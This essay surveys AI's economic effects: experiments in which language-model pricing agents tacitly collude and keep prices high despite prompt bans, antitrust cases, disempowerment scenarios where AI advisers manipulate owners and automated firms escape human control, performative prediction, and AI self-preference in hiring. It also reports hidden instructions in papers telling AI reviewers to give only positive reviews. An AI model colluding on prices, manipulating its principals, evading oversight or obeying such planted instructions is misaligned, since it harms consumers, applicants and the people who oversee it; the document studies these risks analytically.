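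The notes suggested that the model kept prices high to avoid price wars. Of the 88,419 sentences in them, 239 mentioned price wars, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and erased its other notes. Prices rose by an average of 0.039, or about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by about as much. This is better evidence than the model's own explanation of its choices, but the effect was small and the notes rarely mentioned price wars, so avoiding them probably explains only part of the high prices.

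Instructions that should have lowered prices did not always do so. In 2025 the researchers told the model to prefer early profits to later ones, which should make a future price war less of a deterrent to cutting prices. Prices hardly changed, and the model's plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. A shopkeeper could not rely on asking the model whether it would collude, either. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it would not.

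They repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, using the instructions about profitability. Prices averaged 1.79, and Δ was about 0.43. That is well below GPT-4's result with the same instructions but still far from competitive.

Real competitors may use models from different companies. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, placed four sellers in a similar market and ran them on the cheapest models from four developers. When all the sellers used the same model, Δ was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini and 0.24 for DeepSeek. GPT sellers made no collusive profit because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and customers stopped buying.

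Mixing the models did not reliably restore competition. Mixed markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than markets where all four sellers used a single model from the mix. Only a market with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Among the three models that colluded, Gemini earned the least in mixed markets because the others priced a few cents below it. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. Prices could stay high even though Gemini rarely retaliated, which is hard to reconcile with a strict system of punishment. Lee's results come from small models with little or no reasoning switched on, so the ranking may not hold for the developers' stronger models.

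Telling AI systems not to collude may not help much. *Institutional AI* (2026) studied language-model firms that can divide markets among themselves without communicating. Lee reports that a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion in that study, but outside enforcement did. All these experiments use simplified markets with a handful of sellers. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), an overview of the research, notes that economists still disagree about how large the threat is in practice.

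### What the law can reach

American competition law permits rivals to charge similar prices if each decides independently. According to *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025), courts often look for "plus factors", additional evidence that can turn parallel conduct into a violation. A firm might supply such evidence if it chose a less accurate pricing program because its rivals used it, since that would be against its own interest. Two firms would not supply such evidence by separately installing the best program they can find. In *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* (2020), Calvano and colleagues pointed out that programs might learn to collude without their owners knowing.

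The best-known American case was easier to bring because it involved contracts and shared data. In August 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, over an "algorithmic pricing scheme" that the department said harmed millions of renters. It alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private information about their leases, which the software used to recommend rents to all of them.

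In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement, subject to a judge's approval. RealPage's software would no longer use competitors' private data when recommending a rent, and it could train on such data only if the data was at least 12 months old. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing but would have to accept a court-appointed monitor.

States have gone further in some respects. In October 2025 New York's governor signed a law against setting rents with software that combines data from competing landlords. RealPage sued the following month to block it, arguing that it restricted free speech. A California law that took effect in January 2026 covers pricing software in all industries. It forbids companies to use a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy or to coerce others into adopting the algorithm's prices, and it makes lawsuits over such conduct harder to dismiss early.

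These measures mainly concern shared software and pooled data. They would do little about two sellers whose separate programs track each other's public prices, and they would not affect the shops in the lamp example. Regulating the instructions given to a language model would also be difficult, because Fish and colleagues found that a harmless-looking sentence about profitability raised prices substantially. Even so, officials have started to expect firms to understand their software. In May 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior official in the Justice Department, said that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

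Calvano and colleagues suggested that authorities could demand a suspect program and test it in a simulation of its market, which they could not do with a human manager. The result would depend heavily on the choice of test. In the experiments of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, an investigator who only forced price cuts would have seen what looked like punishment in almost every pair, but one who also forced price rises would have seen the same response to a seller that had not undercut anyone.

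## Theories of an economy that escapes human direction, from 2014

Pricing programs that keep prices high harm buyers but still make money for their owners, who can replace them. Since 2014, several writers have argued that an economy of far more capable systems could stop benefiting anyone, including the systems' owners, without any one system turning against people. No one has observed such an economy, so the argument depends on whether each step follows from the one before.

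### An economy with nobody to benefit

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a future with many competing machine minds instead of a single dominant one. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's guide to part of the book, summarises his argument. Digital workers are cheap to copy, so their owners have reason to add copies as long as each one earns more than it costs to run. If an hour of work paid $20 and the computing for it cost $1, owners would keep adding copies until pay fell to about $1 an hour, which no person could live on. People would then depend on savings or state support.

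Meanwhile the machine minds keep competing, and owners copy the ones that earn most, whether or not those minds enjoy anything. If minds without consciousness can do the same work more cheaply, they eventually replace the conscious ones, leaving an advanced civilisation "with nobody there to benefit". Bostrom compared it to a Disneyland without children. In this account people lose their earning power early, and the last conscious beings may disappear much later.

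The guide's writer thought mass poverty fairly unlikely, because people would do well if they owned some capital, kept others from taking it and did not multiply too fast. The guide also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who advised studying such a world from its residents' point of view before rejecting it. That advice is sensible, but it applies only if the world has conscious residents.

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2016), in *Ascended Economy?*, described how a company might lose its human purposes through ordinary business decisions. His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys the car to drive her child to football. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots,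 and each change raises profits. Later an automated fund owns the company, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies, so output keeps growing even though no person wants any of it.

Alexander also imagined a closed loop of two companies, one turning steel into mining robots and the other using mining robots to produce steel. They could trade with each other forever without any other customer. He mentioned the $23 million fly textbook on Amazon as a real case of an accidental loop, but that loop only changed prices on a web page. The two companies would need energy, land and spare parts, and their suppliers would want something in return.

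A more plausible risk in Alexander's essay is gradual drift. If a hundred companies stand between a mine and the final consumer, and each passes on 99% of what the next one wanted, only about 37% is left at the end. These errors don't necessarily accumulate, because a carmaker will send back bad steel. But this only corrects problems that the next company can check for and cares about, not a harm that only people at the end of the chain would notice. Alexander doubted that the future would look like this, because he expected superintelligent AI to arrive before anyone could build a whole economy around lesser systems.

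### Goals that are easy to measure

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) gave a reason the drift might get worse as machines improve. Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is best at goals that people can measure quickly. A program can test thousands of ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it cannot use the same method to help him decide whether he should, because no quick measurement shows whether her election would lead to the society he wants.

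Institutions therefore give their systems a substitute target, such as profit or the number of reported crimes. Suppose a town has 1,000 crimes a year and residents report 600 of them. To reduce reports by 100, the police could prevent about 167 crimes or discourage 100 victims from reporting. A system that counts only reports will favour whichever takes less effort. People can spot this and choose a better target, and Christiano expected such repairs to work for a while. But as society becomes more complicated, people need machines to make the repairs too, and those machines also work towards something measurable.

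He thought there might be no moment at which everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would get richer for some time, and experts would have reasonable arguments on both sides. Investors would still own profitable companies on paper, but their advisers would manipulate them into believing that their money was having the effects they wanted. The essay also describes a second scenario in which AI systems seek influence for themselves and then fail all at once. The slow scenario can happen without AI systems seeking influence, as long as they strongly optimise poor targets.

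### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch set out the most detailed sequence of events and called the resulting network of companies the production web.

1. Technology companies sell software that recommends business decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, including settling disputes between staff. Companies that use it pull ahead, so others adopt it.
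2. Automated companies answer faster and handle more negotiations at once, and they begin to trade mainly with one another. The reason is easy to see in a job that passes through five companies. If each replies within an hour, the job takes five hours. If one needs three days for a manager's approval, it takes over three days, and the other four have reason to find a faster partner.
3. Slower companies lose contracts, and then automate or shrink. The software also learns to write software, including upgrades to itself. Within a few years machines replace all the human workers at most companies in the web, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.
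4. Banks run by people become too slow, so the companies switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the payment records they would need for an audit.
5. Consumers receive excellent goods at very low prices. Each company is roughly maximising production in its industry, as intended. Its directors, however, can no longer tell whether it is serving people or just keeping them content, and nobody can easily show a court that consumers have suffered harm.
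6. People eventually agree that the companies' goals conflict with human survival. By then they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut down the well-defended facilities. The companies use up farmland, drinking water or oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

People lose most of their influence in the fourth and fifth steps, while life is improving by the usual measures.

Critch then changed the details but kept the same ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate as well, and regulators demand fuller reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow richer until stricter countries relax their own rules. He called this a "robust agent-agnostic process", which tends towards the same result whichever people, companies or programs carry out its steps. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless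 example, because if one member stops to look in a shop window, the others walk on and that person catches up. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explained that the structure of a market, such as its monopolies, unions and regulation, may predict the outcome better than the choices of particular firms.

If this is right, shutting down one dangerous company will not help much, because a rival will take over its business. Critch therefore wanted to reduce competitive pressure as well as to give each AI system strong preferences against harming people.

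The variations illustrate his idea but do not show that the ending is likely, since he wrote each of them to end the same way. The early steps have some precedent. On stock exchanges, fast trading firms took over most of the work of human market makers, and rivals had to match their speed. No comparable precedent supports the last step, in which companies that supply people with cheap goods go on to destroy what people need to live.

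### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, asked why economies, governments and cultures have served people even moderately well. Deliberate control, through votes, laws, strikes and boycotts, is one reason. They argue that a less visible and perhaps more important reason is that these institutions could not work without people. Companies, for example, have had to pay workers and sell things that customers want. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%.

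Governments have likewise needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Suppose a government raises $80 billion of its $100 billion budget from taxes on wages. Strikes that cut wages by a quarter would cost it $20 billion, so it has good reason to listen to the strikers. If automated companies paid most of the taxes and wages brought in only $10 billion, the same strikes would cost it $2.5 billion. Police and soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, a risk that a government with automated forces would not face in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to "rentier states", which live largely on oil or similar income and depend less on their citizens' consent.

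The argument about culture is similar. Ideas have needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could pass on ideas without human followers. An early example is Sydney, an erratic personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their texts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

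Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies and governments to replace people in all these roles. Even the expectation of automation could speed up this replacement. If students and employers stop investing in skills that machines may soon have, human workers become less capable, which makes machines more attractive. A company that profits from automation can also fund lobbying and advertising, which weakens the laws and attitudes that might have slowed automation.

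They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live well but direct a shrinking part of the economy. For instance, if consumers' spending doubles while the economy grows twentyfold, their share falls from 70% to 7%. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot afford necessities, because automated industries outbid them for land and energy or because nobody finds it profitable to supply them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents a similar path as a flowchart, from widespread use of AI through lost jobs to people who cannot pay for basic needs. The flowchart gives the order of events but cannot show how likely they are or how quickly they would happen.

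*Gradual Disempowerment* also contains a simplified mathematical model, based on simulations by Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do everything. An invented example shows how this is possible. Building a house takes ten jobs of one day each, so ten workers finish one house a day. When machines take over five of the jobs, the workers concentrate on the other five and finish two houses a day, which makes each worker more valuable. If machines then do nine of the ten jobs, but no more than 36 jobs a day in total, they can keep up with only four houses a day, which need only four workers. The other six compete for the same work and drive wages down, although no machine can yet do the tenth job. A period of rising wages would therefore not refute the theory.

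### Would owners and consumers keep control?

Alexander raised an objection to his own scenario, which is that companies need customers and investors, and this seems to keep people in charge. The first companies have to sell to people, and later ones have to sell to people or to companies that sell to people. The chain of investors also ends with people. If someone set up an automated charity for mathematics that held 0.1% of all money, about 0.1% of the economy would serve mathematics, and the rest would still mostly serve human wishes.

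Kulveit and colleagues reply that most consumers get their money from work. If wages disappear, those consumers lose their influence on what companies produce unless dividends or government payments replace their income. People who own a lot of shares would be much less likely to lose their influence than people who own none. Some people might therefore keep control of the economy, but it doesn't follow that people in general would.

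Another worry is that companies with no interest in people would outgrow those that spend money on them. Christiano answered this in an exchange with Critch below the 2021 essay. He considered an investor who saves 95% of income and spends the rest on human needs, while the average investor saves 99%. He estimated that the first investor's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If both earn the same return, the fall is closer to a third, which strengthens his case. The investor would still be nearly 7,000 times richer than at the start.

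Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but he thought ignoring human values could bring a larger advantage early on. In his example, a group in one country develops more ruthless and productive businesses, and a rival country copies them to keep up. Christiano asked why ruthless businesses would do better than businesses that also invested heavily but cared about people, and why the ruthless ones would cooperate across borders. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would normally lose business. Critch suggested that automated companies might find deals that benefited both sides, but he gave no concrete case that settled the point, so the claim that competition would make human survival unaffordable looks weak.

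But owning shares does not guarantee control. Another participant in the exchange pointed out that a company can raise its share price by poisoning the town where its shareholders live. Large shareholders could stop it if they received honest advice and the company obeyed them. Both conditions depend on how well the AI systems are aligned, meaning how far they do what the people they work for want.

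### Is it enough to align each system?

Christiano thought the production web was a story about badly aligned systems. He argued that a well-aligned company would also automate, trade quickly and produce efficiently, but would use the proceeds for its shareholders. He asked why an automated chief executive that cared about its directors would not explain to them where things were heading.

Critch answered that the directors would already have told the automated executive to go faster. At first the executive meets them regularly to check that its decisions match their wishes. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors hold fewer, even after the executive warns them that its decisions will suit them less well. Every board would prefer all companies to slow down, but none wants to do so alone. Suppose two companies each earn $10 million a year with regular meetings. If one drops the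 meetings, it wins contracts from the other and earns $12 million, while the other earns $7 million. If both drop them, the extra mistakes leave each with $9 million, less than they started with, even though each executive followed its instructions.

Christiano regarded an executive as a standard example of a misaligned system if it keeps its directors content from day to day while moving away from what they really want, or if it behaves well only when they can check. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree because small faults can accumulate. A system that gets 99.99% of decisions right will almost certainly make at least one mistake in a million decisions. Christiano accepted that alignment comes in degrees but replied that the systems in the story knew they could do much better for their owners and did not care.

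Christiano and Critch may have differed mainly over how much work checking takes. One participant suggested that if a small team could check the executive in a couple of days, a board that skipped the check would start with only a slight misalignment. If checking took a large part of the effort needed to train the system, the system would not have been well aligned to begin with. Christiano's argument is stronger for the final steps of the production web, because an adviser that lets its clients run out of oxygen without a clear warning has failed them. Critch's is stronger for lesser harms such as the flash crash, in which many firms' safety limits worked as intended and buyers still withdrew at the same time.

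Others asked why aligned systems would not negotiate the slowdown that all the boards wanted. The pricing experiments suggest that programs can show such restraint without instruction, though in those experiments restraint raised their owners' profits. An agreement to slow down for safety would have to cover companies that gain by breaking it, and Critch noted that antitrust law can hinder bargaining between rivals.

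Aligning an AI system with its owner also does not protect anyone else. Software that raises rents may do exactly what landlords want at tenants' expense. Kulveit and colleagues go further, arguing that every system could follow its instructions while the economy or the state as a whole drifted away from human interests. Christiano and Critch mostly debated whether shareholders would lose control, but keeping shareholders in control could still leave out people who own nothing.

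### Could governments step in?

The researcher Carl Shulman argued in the same exchange that governments would stop the production web. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced over $40 trillion a year, and China over $14 trillion. So a few governments could force a slowdown and afford it, and they had invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than their own survival. If their AI advisers were honest, they would warn these governments that unregulated competition might kill them. Shulman thought the governments would then bargain, much as nuclear powers have avoided destroying one another.

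Critch was less confident. He gave a probability of at least 10% that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until it caused human extinction, and at most about 3% that a single power would take over. These numbers are his judgement, not the output of a model. Christiano had written in 2019 that countries which slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. This is consistent with his reply to Critch, because the 2019 scenario assumes that people have failed to align AI systems.

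Shulman's argument works best when leaders can see a serious danger to themselves. Stock exchanges adopted circuit breakers after an obvious crash. Governments would get no such warning of relative disempowerment, since it could happen while shops were full and tax revenue was rising, and leaders might be among the last to lose anything.

Redistribution would help people who lost their wages, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it only moves the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens who live on government payments no longer fund the government, which could threaten to cut them off. The safety of the economy would then depend on the safety of the state, which would also be under pressure to automate. This is a good reason not to rely on payments alone, but it does not show that payments must fail. Before people's work loses its value, for example, a country could give them shares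 that the government cannot easily take back. Kulveit and colleagues list responses such as limits on AI influence and stronger democratic control, but they concede that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment".

### What evidence could count against the theory

The central empirical premise is that AI will replace human labour almost everywhere, whereas earlier machines took over particular tasks and left other tasks to people. If AI spread through most industries for decades while labour's share of output stayed near 60%, the premise would look wrong. Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring AI's share of output, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much they spend without supervision and how much popular culture they produce. Researchers have begun to measure changes in hiring and publishing, but a change in one industry is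 weak evidence of a change across all industries.

The theory also assumes that companies with less human oversight do better, but Knight Capital's failure in 2012 shows that weak controls can be very expensive. If companies that keep people in charge of important decisions match their rivals' profits over many years, competition will not push them out. Experiments with AI agents that buy and sell can test whether automated companies prefer automated partners.

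Evidence on whether governments neglect people they no longer need is harder to get. Oil states provide some evidence that they do, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so oil income alone does not determine how a government treats its people. Even the richest oil state needs people to staff its police and army, and no historical case shows what would happen without that need.

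*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and a related scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Advanced AI depends on chip factories, power stations and large investments. Mass unemployment could shrink the markets that pay for them or lead to political unrest that disrupts them. Either could halt AI progress long before people permanently lost control, although the resulting society might be unpleasant to live in.

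## How competing algorithms change what people later decide, from 2020

Critch and Christiano imagined institutions that people can no longer steer, but software can also affect decisions that people still make by changing the evidence, procedures and options they have before they deliberate. In the simplest case, a model's predictions change its own data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave the example of a bank that judges a loan applicant risky and so charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. They called a prediction performative when people or machines respond to it in ways that change what it predicts. Companies usually retrain a model when its data change, but here the new data already reflect the old model's effects.

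### When retraining settles

An invented example shows what can happen next. Suppose 5% of a group of borrowers would default if the bank predicted no risk and charged its lowest rate. Each percentage point of predicted risk raises the interest rate, which adds half a point to the default rate. If the bank retrains its model every year on the latest defaults, then

next prediction = 5 + 0.5 × current prediction

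Starting from 6%, the predictions rise to 8%, 9% and 9.5%, approaching 10%, where retraining no longer changes them. If each point of predicted risk instead added 1.2 points of defaults, the predictions would climb from 6% to 12.2%, 19.6% and 28.6%, and pass 50% in the fifth round. This multiplier, the number of points of defaults added per point of predicted risk, is the loop gain of the bank's feedback loop. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that plain retraining under such a rule generally settles only if the multiplier is between −1 and 1.

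Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if no other available model would do better on the data that result from its own use:

θ* = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ*)

Here θ stands for a model's settings, ℓ is its error on one case z, and D(θ*) is the data that appear while the model with settings θ* is in use. They proved that retraining reaches a single stable point if

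ε < γ / β

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the settings change by one unit. The curvature γ measures how sharply the error rises as the settings move away from the best ones, and β limits how much a shift in the data can change the correction that retraining makes. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. With squared errors, β equals γ, so the data must move less than the model does to guarantee that this distance shrinks, as in the bank example.

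Sometimes people respond to predictions too abruptly for any stable point to exist. A navigation app, for example, might predict whether a shortcut will be jammed. If it predicts a jam, drivers stay away and the road is clear. The retrained model then predicts a clear road, and drivers fill it. In a simpler example with the same structure, Perdomo and colleagues found that retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

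Competing models make it harder for a firm to tell whether its predictions will settle or keep rising as it retrains. Suppose two banks lend to the same borrowers, and each percentage point of default risk that either bank predicts raises the default rate by 0.6 points. A bank that tests its own model while the other's stays fixed will measure a multiplier of 0.6, which suggests that its predictions will settle. But when both banks retrain, the multiplier is 1.2, and their predictions keep rising.

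*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to competing models and found that retraining still reaches a stable point under fairly mild assumptions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a broader but weaker guarantee for cases such as navigation apps that share roads. If each app learns well enough over time, a random draw from the whole history of their models is stable on average. However, drivers use only the current models, which may still be changing.

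### Accurate predictions with bad results

At the first bank's stable point, the model predicts 10% defaults and 10% of borrowers default. Half of those defaults result from the bank's own interest rates, but its records don't show this, so a manager who checked the model would find only that it was accurate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, compare a stable point to an echo chamber because the data it produces cannot refute the model.

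Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that predictions can match outcomes on average while explaining none of the differences between cases. Suppose a trusted agency gives each of 100 banks a 50% chance of a run, and the warning frightens depositors into causing runs at 50 of them. The forecast looks well calibrated, but if the agency had predicted no runs, there might have been none, and that forecast would have been more accurate and less harmful.

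Choosing the model with the lowest error does not solve the problem either. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, in which a model adapts to people's behaviour, from steering, in which it pushes them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the prediction. With one choice of numbers, the stable model predicts heads 75% of the time for one type of coin, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The model with the lowest error predicts 83%, although heads then comes up only 77% of the time. Its error is lower because the higher prediction makes the coin more lopsided, and therefore easier to predict. A video platform that wants accurate predictions has a similar reason to make its viewers' tastes more predictable.

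Hardt proposes stabilising strong feedback by penalising large predictions during retraining. In the runaway version of the bank example, a penalty that halves each new prediction makes the model settle at 6.25%. The loop is then stable, but actual defaults are 12.5%, twice the forecast. His finding that two rounds of retraining are enough to calculate the multiplier may be more useful for human evaluation. The bank's predictions rose by 6.2 points and then by 7.44, a ratio of 1.2, so it could detect the runaway loop in its second year if nothing else had changed.

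### Job applications lose meaning

Employers and job applicants now both use language models, and employers learn less from a well-written application than they used to. A tailored cover letter was what economists call a signal. It was informative largely because it took effort, and able, interested workers were more willing to make that effort.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied hiring on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short proposal and a price for small coding jobs. They scored proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each fitted the job. Before language models, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67. After March 2024, the equivalent price cut was $14.85. Because scores had become more spread out, their estimates imply that the value of each point fell more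 steeply, from about $9.20 to about $3.30. Scores also stopped predicting whether the worker would complete the job successfully.

They then simulated a market in which proposals carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These simulated effects are closer to a worst case, since real employers still valued a good proposal to some extent.

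Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, followed the same site after it introduced an AI writing tool in April 2023. Workers used the tool for only 16.8% of cover letters, yet the correlation between tailored letters and callbacks fell by 52%. The fall began in the first month and also affected letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell the two kinds apart. GPT-4 had come out a month earlier, and some workers may have used that instead.

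Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. This probably helps established workers and hurts newcomers. But Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, completed jobs or wages, so employers seem to have found a workable substitute, at least for the few months they studied.

Evidence from other settings is mixed. In *Labor market signals* (2026), language models improved weak applicants' letters the most, but this didn't lead to more interview invitations because the models mostly improved standard passages that mattered little. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using the models placed more value on good letters written by people. On Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI can either reduce the differences between applicants or reveal their skill more clearly, depending on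 the conditions.

Employers also have good reason to automate. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin explained that an employer on Freelancer.com may receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. A language model can rank them quickly, but its ranking may depend on who or what wrote them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés from before the spread of generative AI, had several models write their own versions, and had each model choose between its version and the human one. Most of the models strongly preferred their own, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. Simple measures, such as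 telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from, reduced the preference by 17% to 63%.

The effect is smaller when every applicant uses AI. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 models write letters for 500 candidates and nine models grade them out of ten. When the graders had only the letters, those from the most favoured model scored 0.45 points above average. When they also had the candidates' CVs, the largest advantage was 0.12 points. In the worst pairing of models, about 8% of strong candidates lost their places to weaker ones because of the model that wrote their letters. Letters from small models that run free on a laptop scored lowest, so applicants who can't pay for a better model may be at a disadvantage. Most of the ranking reflected the CV, which suggests that employers should give AI screeners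 as much factual information as possible.

### Papers and reviews written by machines

Science has a similar problem, because some researchers use language models to improve their papers and others use them to write the reviews that help decide what gets published. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) used word frequencies in reviews for several AI conferences to estimate that language models had written or substantially altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline.

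Pangram, a company that sells AI-detection software, estimated that AI wrote about 21% of the roughly 76,000 reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, and about 1% of the submitted papers, counting only text written entirely by AI. These estimates are more useful for describing the conference as a whole than for judging any one reviewer. The workload helps explain why reviewers use AI. At four hours each, 76,000 reviews would take over 300,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 150 people. AI-written papers add to that workload, which gives reviewers another reason to use AI.

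Some authors have begun to write for AI reviewers. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported hidden instructions in 17 papers whose lead authors came from 14 institutions. The instructions, in white or tiny type, told AI systems to give only positive reviews. One co-author defended them as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who used AI. These papers show that the practice exists but give little indication of how common it is. The instructions have no effect on a human reader, so these authors must have thought an AI system would probably review their work.

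Machine reviews also reduce the benefit of asking several reviewers. Suppose each of three people has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8%. If they all paste the paper into the same model, and it also has a 20% chance of missing the flaw, all three reviews will probably repeat its mistake, so the chance stays close to 20%. When all three reviews miss the flaw, the editor sees three favourable reviews in both cases.

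### Fewer real alternatives

Ranking systems can also change the options people choose from. In 2018 Facebook changed its news feed to favour posts that led to comments and shares. According to internal Facebook documents that the Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021, one Polish political party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Voters comparing the parties may not have known that at least one had rewritten its messages to suit the algorithm. The estimate is the party's own, and politicians have other reasons to attack one another.

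AI search creates a similar incentive for websites. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2024) found in *GEO* that the best methods of rewriting a web page, such as adding quotations and statistics, raised its visibility in AI-generated answers by up to 40%. If ten pages have equal space in an answer and one gains 40%, its share rises from 10% to 14% and each of the others falls to about 9.6%. Once all ten have made the same changes, each is back to 10%, but readers can no longer find a plain version. Sellers have the same reason to write product descriptions, and perhaps eventually design products, for AI shopping agents. Xu and colleagues warn of a comparable "lock-in" in hiring, where the résumé styles that dominant models prefer could gradually crowd out others.

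Physical investments are much harder to undo than changes to a website, which can restore an old page in an afternoon. High-frequency trading firms, for instance, had more reason to oppose batch auctions once they had paid for faster links. Or suppose a retailer builds a warehouse in which only robots can find the goods, and converting it for human workers would cost $40 million. A modest drawback for customers might have been enough to stop the plan before construction, but critics would now have to show a harm worth more than $40 million.

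### Have markets and machines always done this?

People have never deliberated from a neutral starting point. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an influential economic forecast would change the economy and so turn out wrong. According to *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026), the sociologists MacKenzie and Millo showed that a formula for pricing options "made itself true" because traders used it. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, quotes the philosopher John Dewey, who thought in the 1920s that steam and electricity had changed how people associate more than all earlier influences had.

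These examples show that the basic mechanism is old. Its effects can also fade, since option prices fitted the formula less well after the 1987 crash. Lazar sees an important difference in software that can monitor people's dealings with one another and intervene in real time. A railway changed where people could live, but it did not adjust itself after each journey.

The new changes can also be very fast, as they were in the first month of the Freelancer.com tool. But employers on the site adapted just as quickly, so speed alone is a weak reason to treat these changes differently. Missing records are a more serious problem. Most employers cannot see which applicants used AI, and detection tools are unreliable. Cui and colleagues could study the question only because the site had recorded each click on its writing tool.

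Even good records may not provide a fair comparison. Only paying members could use the tool, so the researchers could compare members' letters with those of other workers. But the other workers were affected too, because employers had come to trust everyone's letters less. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by using résumés written before generative AI, but the supply of those is fixed.

A firm can sometimes create the comparison it needs. The bank in the earlier example could charge a few hundred randomly chosen borrowers its lowest rate and see that only 5% default. It would learn more from that small experiment than from years of accurate predictions. A single employer cannot run a similar test on cover letters, because it cannot place a random group of applicants in a job market without AI. The objection is right that this kind of influence is old, but that does not mean people can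 still study and correct it as they did before.

### Returning to interviews and exam halls

People have reversed some of these changes. In 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would bring back at least one round of in-person interviews. The accountancy body ACCA decided to end most remote exams from March 2026 because of cheating. Each organisation could act without waiting for its rivals and still knew how to run its older procedure.

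*Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026) models a recruiter who reads applicants' résumés and also tests whether they understand their work. Those who do always pass, and some of the others pass by luck. Suppose 100 applicants have equally impressive résumés but only 40 understand their work. A recruiter who picks one at random has a 40% chance of choosing someone who does. If the test catches 80% of the other 60, then 52 people pass, and the chance of choosing well among them rises to 77%.

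Half-hour interviews with 60 applicants, however, would take 30 hours, too long for a small freelance job. The employer will probably interview five, and may choose them by price, reputation or the same AI-written letters. In-person interviews also exclude people who cannot travel. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) proposes a quicker alternative in which applicants choose between two tracks with different requirements for what they submit. In theory, this recovers the information that remains in their applications, with no additional test, but only if applicants respond to the tracks as the model predicts.

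These changes are harder to reverse when nobody can do it alone. A political party that returns to positive posts may lose readers to its rivals, and a website that removes its added statistics may disappear from AI answers. Scientific journals would have to invent an equivalent of the exam hall rather than return to one, because their reviewers have always worked unsupervised.

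## Language-model agents that buy, sell and negotiate, from 2023

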